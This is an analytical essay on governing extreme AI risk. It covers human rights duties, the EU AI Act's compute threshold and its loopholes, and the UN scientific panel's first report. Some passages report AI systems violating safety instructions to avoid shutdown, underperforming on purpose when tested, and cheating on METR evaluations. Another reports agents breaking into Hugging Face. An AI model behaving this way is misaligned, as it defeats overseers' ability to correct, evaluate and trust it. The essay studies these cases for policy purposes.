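International texts, such as the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, give human dignity as the reason human rights exist. In some legal systems, courts also enforce dignity as a limit on the government. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. Used this way, dignity restricts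 what a government may do to prevent mass death but does not oblige it to prevent it.

The right to life is a better source for such an obligation. International law requires states to protect human rights as well as respect them, and the Council of Europe's commentary calls this an obligation of result, which leaves states free to choose the means. The European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to dangerous activities in 2004, in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The Court held that states must regulate such activities in advance, including by licensing and supervising them. The argument is that a training run that could lead to mass deaths is also a dangerous activity, so a state that leaves it unregulated is failing in its duty. Druzin and colleagues reason the same way about extinction.

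The objection is that human rights law deals with identifiable victims and with conduct that a court can attribute to someone. The AI treaty follows this pattern: the commentary on Article 9 refers to tracing actions back to "specific individuals or entities", and Article 14 covers complaints from the persons concerned. No one can show before a catastrophe that they are more at risk than anybody else, and afterwards there may be nobody left to complain, or no remedy worth having. If a criminal steals a model and uses it to make a virus, it is hard to establish the developer's share of the blame and harder still to establish the state's. The treaty does not fill these gaps, because its drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

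The European Court of Human Rights dealt with part of this problem in a 2024 climate case. It rejected the complaints of four elderly Swiss women because climate change had not affected any of them severely enough to make her a victim. It did let an association of elderly Swiss women sue, and it ruled against Switzerland, so a court can hear a case about a widely shared danger. But the judges had decades of climate measurements to rely on, just as the judges in the Istanbul case had the experts' warning, and there is much less evidence about an AI catastrophe.

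The objection is stronger against remedies than against prevention, because Article 16 requires states to assess risks whether or not there is a victim. It is still unsettled how likely a disaster must be before the duty to protect life requires more than an assessment, and a government that doubts the danger could defend doing very little.

For most catastrophes, then, dignity adds little to the right to life. The exception is the case Druzin and colleagues describe, in which people lose control of a powerful AI that goes on acting for their good. Nobody dies, so the right to life does not apply. Article 7 does, because people who no longer decide anything important about their lives have lost the autonomy it protects. But Article 7 protects each person's choices, so it might not apply if people still had a wide choice of jobs, homes and friends in a world they no longer governed.

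The commentary on Article 15 comes closer to addressing this danger by recommending, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The passage concerns systems that make or shape decisions affecting human rights, and its drafters probably had welfare offices and courts in mind. Later courts could still apply these provisions more broadly. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards, and a judge might use Article 7 to decide what protecting life requires of a state that hosts a frontier developer.

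### The exemptions and the case for them

Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, warned during the talks that without enforceable rights the treaty would become a declaration of principles. Hoxtell reports that they asked for independent oversight and explicit bans on some uses. Article 26 partly meets the first request by requiring oversight bodies to act independently, but the treaty itself bans no uses of AI. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, with Ævarsdóttir (2024) as rapporteur, considered the criticisms and proposed improvements to the draft. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* calls the treaty a commendable achievement but objects to the national security exemption and to a "get-out clause for the private sector".

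Those who defend the exemptions say that they were needed for wide participation. Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among the EU governments that preferred a flexible treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. They gave up little, because the AI Act would bind companies in their own countries anyway. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, pressed for flexibility, above all over private companies. It would probably not have signed a text that bound developers directly. Hoxtell accepts that the compromises made the treaty more accessible and adaptable, but expects them to weaken its effect.

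The exemptions greatly limit what the treaty can do about extreme risk. They cover military systems, national security work and most of what a laboratory does before release, all areas where a catastrophe could begin. China took no part in the negotiations. Many states have signed the treaty, but two years after it opened for signature none had ratified it, not even those whose objections had shaped the text.

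The defence is also stronger because states can tighten their commitments later. A party may amend its declaration on private companies at any time, and according to the commentary, the drafters expect governments with lighter arrangements to develop them as their regulation evolves. But the drafters set no date for this, and no party is obliged to do it.

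## The EU AI Act: a computing threshold in a law meant to be technology-neutral

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without separate national laws. The EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the Council of Europe's convention to private companies. Unlike the convention, the Act has a special tier of duties for the most capable AI models.

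The AI Act is an EU law rather than a treaty, but it sets the same rules for 27 states and also covers developers outside them. A company that supplies a model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based, and a company from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend this to indirect sales. If an American developer supplies a model only to another American firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe, the Commission, the EU's executive, treats the developer as having put the model on the European market, unless the developer has clearly excluded that market. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

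When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it wanted a definition of AI that was as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. The tier for the most capable models nevertheless depends on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, counted across all of a model's training.

### Who falls into the tier

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. As a working test, the Commission asks whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of all such models have duties on documentation and copyright. The Act has a special tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

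Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. This definition is much wider than extreme AI risk, since it covers threats to dignity as well as to human control and survival. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, a passage from the Act's preamble, mentions major accidents and the spread of false or discriminatory content. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list covers loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and dangers to fundamental rights, as well as chemical, biological,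 radiological and nuclear incidents.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, like the definition of a frontier system, and the Commission expects it to rise. Because comparing every new model with the best ones would be laborious, Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

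A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and to give notice before training starts if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

A developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It can submit benchmark scores, including forecast ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, may help a developer meet its duties, but it does not take the model out of the systemic-risk tier. These rules are precautionary because the developer has to act when the evidence is inconclusive.

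The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and its guidelines exclude models that perform only a narrow set of tasks. A model that was good only at designing dangerous proteins might therefore stay outside the tier.

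### Working out the number

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

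A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article, cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it from RTR, the Austrian regulator. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold.

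The formula works for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. A developer can instead calculate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes a chip running at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Renting them at two dollars an hour each would cost around 11 million dollars, which is a lot for a university but not for a large technology company.

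The total includes fine-tuning and the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it then discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, keep it private, and release a smaller model that has much of the parent's ability but stays under the threshold.

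The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Duties, the Code of Practice and enforcement

Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires developers in the tier to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The Commission considers that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, so these duties apply before release. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some duties below this tier but have no exemption within it.

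A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures. Following it gives companies a simple way to show compliance, and those that don't must show it by other means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

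The Code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk and to set a level that they consider unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that it gives them too little guidance on how to put this into practice. Two companies could both follow the Code and stop at quite different levels of risk. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework, in Europe or elsewhere, has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

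The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

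The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test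 results. That will require staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### How the number goes out of date

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the same capability needs a ninth of the compute after two years. A developer could then use only 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match the model that took 3.6 × 10^25, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

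The real rate is uncertain. It depends on which abilities researchers measure, and an improvement that helps large models may do little for small ones. The table shows the same calculation with a slower and a faster assumed rate.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until the need falls to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 22 months |
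| Threefold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Sixfold | 6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Even at the slow rate, the capability becomes available below the threshold in less than two years.

More models are passing the threshold because developers have been spending more on training and chips have become faster. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of models in the tier as "a handful of companies". In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

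Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If the tier is meant for the most advanced models, the Commission should raise the threshold, because otherwise the tier will fill with models well behind the frontier. The Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities supports this reading. But if the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, gains in efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, because models trained with less compute become able to give the same help. A model that could guide a novice through the work in 2025 can still do so in 2028, even if fifty better models exist by then.

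The Commission's 2024 document suggests that society may adapt as models advance, which would be one way to reconcile the two aims. Banks might learn to detect AI-written fraud, for example. But finding out whether anyone has adapted to a particular danger requires evidence that a FLOP count does not provide.

### What a training count leaves out

Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which takes computation at run time. A 400-billion-parameter model performs roughly 800 billion operations for each token it produces, so an answer that takes a million tokens of reasoning uses a thousand times as much computation as one that takes a thousand tokens. The longer reasoning often produces a better answer on hard problems, but the computation used to train the model is the same in both cases.

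*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on run-time computation. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute at run time. The Commission's guidelines close some of these gaps. For instance, a developer that combines existing models must count the compute used to train each of them, but the count does not cover run-time compute.

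Systems of many agents raise a similar problem. An agent is an AI program that acts by itself, for example by running code or sending messages. A thousand agents can run on copies of one model without extra training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the Act's distinction between a model and a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface. The threshold applies to the model, but the danger from a group of agents also depends on their number, their tools and their access to the internet.

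In July 2026 AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's leading models were presumably trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so they are already in the Act's systemic-risk tier, and the Act's preamble says that autonomy and access to tools affect systemic risk. The threshold misses groups of agents whose models each fall below it. To cover these, the Commission would have to designate a model because of what other people might build with it.

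The Act also has difficulty covering changes that other people make to a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, this threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the original developer would have to foresee and plan for it.

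The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. A company that kept its best model for its own engineers might avoid the tier while it did so, much as it might avoid the Council of Europe's convention.

The threshold is only partly technology-neutral. It applies equally to all makers, whether a French start-up or an American giant. It is fairly neutral between techniques because it covers any model whose training can be counted in operations, but it is based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from training. Its main weakness is that it may become outdated as the technology changes.

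### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate its training compute before training begins, when it can still improve its security or change its plans. The threshold is also easy to check. A small company that has used 10^23 FLOP can work out with some multiplication that it is far below the threshold, whereas testing whether its model could help make a weapon would require specialists.

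Checking someone else's figure is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves. A regulator can still compare a declared figure with records of chips, electricity and cloud rental, and a developer that had run ten thousand chips for three weeks would need some effort to hide them.

The case for capability thresholds is that they track potential harm more directly than compute thresholds do. A compute threshold treats two models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP identically, even if one was trained mostly on fiction and the other mostly on virology. A capability threshold could distinguish them. It would also last longer, because "able to help a novice make a nerve agent" will mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, however engineers build models by then.

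But nobody can measure a capability until a model has it. If the danger is that a newly trained model is stolen, or that developers lose control of it during development, testing the finished product is too late. Capability measurements are also still unreliable, so their results can be disputed. And if duties depended on capability alone, every developer would have to test for every danger, including the thousands whose models are harmless.

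Under the Act, developers of models above the compute threshold must look for dangers, but they can contest the classification with evidence about their models' capabilities. The Commission can also use such evidence to designate models below the threshold. The Code's commitments for developers in this tier include setting the levels of risk at which they will act. This approach seems right because a simple rule can identify which models need more demanding tests before a final decision, but it works only if the Commission acts on evidence about capabilities.

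So far the compute threshold has received far more attention than the measurement of capabilities. The 2025 guidelines explain how to count discarded training data, but they leave the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities to later legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

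### Amending the number

Lawmakers expected the computing threshold to go out of date. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as an "initial threshold" to be supplemented with capability benchmarks. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than the 27 months between the Salisbury poisoning and the new entries in the chemical weapons schedules.

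A fast procedure for updating the threshold helps only if someone starts it. The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Frequent changes, though, would make it harder for a company planning next year's training run to know which rules will apply to it.

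*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. The proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would set its initial threshold between 10^26 and 10^27. Before adopting a formula, lawmakers would have to settle whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If efficiency tripled each year, a formula that held capability constant would cut the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years. A model at that threshold would cost a little over a million dollars to train at the rental price assumed earlier, so the tier would include many of the small developers that the compute threshold was supposed to spare.

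### Is the tier proportionate?

A developer that objected to the tier could argue that it fails the three-step test of suitability, necessity and proportionality in the strict sense.

Testing, security and incident reports help to reduce systemic risk, so the Act's requirements suit their aim. The compute threshold is less closely linked to that risk, and the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. But suitability is an easy test to pass, and few companies trained models above the threshold when lawmakers enacted it in 2024.

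To show that the threshold fails the necessity test, the developer would have to name a less onerous rule that works as well. Meta's refusal to sign the existing voluntary code suggests that a purely voluntary one would not. A test of capabilities alone would come too late for the duties that begin during training. A threshold of 10^26 is a stronger alternative, because if models between 10^25 and 10^26 no longer pose systemic risk, the law burdens their developers without reducing that risk.

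The Commission would answer that those developers can rebut the presumption. That works for a few unusual models but less well for tens of them, because the Act allows rebuttal only "exceptionally" and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The longer the threshold stays unchanged, the weaker the case for the tier becomes at this step.

The tier's benefits probably outweigh its burdens. It bans no model in advance, and the Commission wants safety measures to be proportionate to the systemic risks. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold, whose evaluations might cost a noticeable share of its training budget. The benefits are hard to state more exactly. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines presented a specific method for calculating risk.

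Courts also review EU legislation leniently, as the banana case showed, so a challenge to Article 51 itself would probably fail. A developer would have a better chance challenging a decision about its own model, such as a recall or the rejection of its rebuttal. The Commission must give reasons for such a decision, and a judge can compare them with the evidence.

All three steps test whether a measure is excessive. A company can use them to argue that the tier covers its model needlessly, but they don't help a citizen who thinks the tier should also cover a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

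## The UN scientific panel: who supplies the evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assesses for the United Nations what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, and they published their first report on 1 July. The panel does not make or recommend rules.

If duties are to rise with risk, someone has to estimate the risk. Under the EU's AI Act, this falls largely to developers, who report their own training compute and test results. A treaty needs a source that rival states can accept, since they are unlikely to trust each other's laboratories. The UN panel is the closest thing to such a source so far, although it has no laboratory and works from existing research.

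### Choosing forty people

The UN General Assembly founded the panel through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications under published criteria and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, whom two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed.

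The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members' backgrounds include the private sector and government, so some may have an interest in what the panel concludes.

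The resolution addresses conflicts of interest through disclosure. Candidates must declare every financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to withdraw from a discussion because of a conflict, or the UN to publish the declarations. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. Outsiders who cannot read the declarations have little basis for judging such a complaint. A week after the panel's preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

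Governments disagreed from the start about the panel's independence from them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text asks the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. Members, as UN experts on mission, promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

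The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs. It may not cover military AI, and it interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Its mandate therefore has much the same gap as the Council of Europe's convention.

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy. The panel did not strictly avoid policy advice, however. It wrote that AI agents represent a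 change that "demands action", and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government that already suspects the UN of wanting control over AI would notice these statements.

### Catastrophe in the first report

The panel's main finding on extreme risk is that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

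The panel's strongest evidence on misuse concerns cyber attacks. Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The best success rate on a test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. The panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make engineered agents, but it lists the size of this risk and when it might lead to a deliberate pandemic as gaps in the evidence.

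The panel writes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and underperform on purpose, which weakens reassuring test results more than alarming ones.

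The report gives no probability for a catastrophe and no range showing how far experts disagree about it. Its economic chapter does give a range of forecasts, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output, and explains that they differ because of their assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, ties its words to numbers, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI panel does not tie "may" to a number, so the word could mean one in a million or one in ten.

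Perhaps no one could honestly have given a probability. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Because this describes a lack of assurance without giving a probability, a regulator cannot use it to calculate expected deaths.

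Members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point. Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. If she is right, the report probably understates unlikely but very severe dangers, which are always contested. But forty people could also agree on a claim that later turns out to be exaggerated, so consensus does not guarantee that the report avoids overstating the danger.

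The panel's members first met in March, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. It contains small errors. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but a later chapter gives the earlier year as 1940. The disclaimer also calls the members' agreement "not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

### The Geneva Dialogue and the American objection

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The same resolution created the panel and the Dialogue. Scientists on the panel describe the evidence, and governments use the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it, together with companies, academics and civil society. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" with no new money from the UN's regular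 budget.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, while the EU's diplomatic service puts the figure at more than 170. The formal product was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's account of four areas of "emerging convergence", which begin with AI's promise for development and the persistent divides between countries in computing power, data and skills.

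Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a network for building capacity, a global fund for AI and an environmental transparency scheme (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). None of these initiatives is mainly about testing frontier systems, which reflects what many governments wanted. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the consultations before Geneva to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no large data centre may see being left behind as the more immediate danger.

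The United States sent working-level officials, whose remarks emphasised adoption and economic growth. It had already objected in February, when the panel's members came up for appointment, although the UN General Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote. The American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

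The objection about authority is weak as a criticism of the panel itself, because the panel has no authority. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The objection would be stronger if a treaty made legal duties depend on the panel's findings, as the proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks might by involving the panel in reviews of thresholds. The complaint about selection already has some merit, because the resolution required published criteria but no explanation of why 40 candidates were chosen and more than 2,500 were not.

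The Dialogue's future is uncertain. The resolution provides for one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### Two other ways to assess a risk

In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a session with the scientists who wrote the underlying report. This makes it hard for a minister to dismiss a sentence that her own officials accepted, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they took figures on emissions by countries' income group out of one summary, although they remained in the full report.

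The AI panel has no such approval step. It had full discretion over the content of its report, including the executive summary, so no government could soften a sentence about loss of control, but none has accepted the report's wording either. A treaty party that disliked a restriction could therefore reject the science behind it without contradicting itself. Government approval would not solve this problem, since the United States approved climate summaries for years and has still withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

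Speed is a more practical reason not to copy the climate panel. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the climate panel's assessment cycle at six to seven years, which allows several rounds of review. The AI panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase.

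The International AI Safety Report is faster and has a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments agreed to it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the interim version, published in May 2024, as independent and international. Full editions came out in January 2025 and early 2026. Countries nominate experts to advise on the report, but the writers decide the content. Its weakness is that one government, Britain's, provides the secretariat. The UN panel has a broader mandate from the Assembly, but it depends on voluntary support, which for the first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy.

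The two bodies are not fully independent. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel relies on the 2026 Safety Report for several central claims, including its account of the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either decide with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. A government should therefore not count agreement between the two as two separate confirmations.

### What a proportionate rule asks of scientists

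The report does little to help estimate expected harm, but it is more useful to a court deciding whether a milder measure would work as well as a ban. The panel judges that the developer of a closed model, one whose parameters stay private, has the greatest ability to prevent misuse, but that this ability is "currently insufficient". A developer that publishes the parameters loses almost all control, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. A state that wanted to restrict the release of a dangerous open model could use this finding to argue that filters would not work as well. But the panel also found over 40 types of AI governance instrument and very little measurement of whether they work in practice. Without that evidence, neither governments nor developers can show whether a mild rule would be enough or a strict one is necessary.

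Even a single measurement can leave a regulator unsure whether a model exceeds a threshold. METR, an American non-profit organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software and research tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by obtaining a passing score without doing the task as intended. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the time horizon, and METR's results were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored them.

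Suppose a law imposed special duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared with a 24-hour threshold | Legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Less than half | No special duties |
| 71 hours | About three times | Duties apply |
| Over 270 hours | More than eleven times | Duties apply |

The model is the same in every row. Unless the law fixed the scoring rule, whoever scored the test would decide whether the duties applied, and a developer scoring its own model would have reason to prefer the strictest treatment of cheating.

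Counting cheating as failure is defensible, since an attempt that exploits a loophole does not prove that the model could have done the work. But the model might have succeeded without cheating had the loophole been closed, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Cheating is also a warning sign that people worried about loss of control should want to investigate. A law that counted it only as failure would exempt a model partly because it cheated.

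The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, a far wider range than the 30% margin the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute. At the panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months, a 24-fold difference equals between a year and a half and more than two and a half years of progress. Even if the result were read as 11.3 hours, models at that level would pass 24 hours within about four to eight months if the trend continued.

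METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Legislators who chose a 24-hour threshold would therefore have set it above the range that the test could reliably measure.

Capability thresholds can still be useful. A law could name the test, specify how to score cheating and require evaluators to report the result under each scoring method. It could also treat cheating as a separate reason for closer examination. The panel cannot run the test, but it could explain which methods specialists accept and how far they disagree. That explanation would be more useful to a court than a single precise-looking number.

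### Access, disclosure and delay

Most of the evidence about frontier systems belongs to the companies that build them. The panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel's own report draws on evidence from a developer, citing Anthropic's announcement in its passage on Mythos.

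The usual reply is to give outside evaluators secure access. They could work on a developer's premises or through a restricted connection, and keep their results but not a copy of the model. Some methods require such access. For example, researchers can train a detector on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate whether the model is being honest. The panel notes that outsiders can check such a detector on closed models only if developers give them deeper access.

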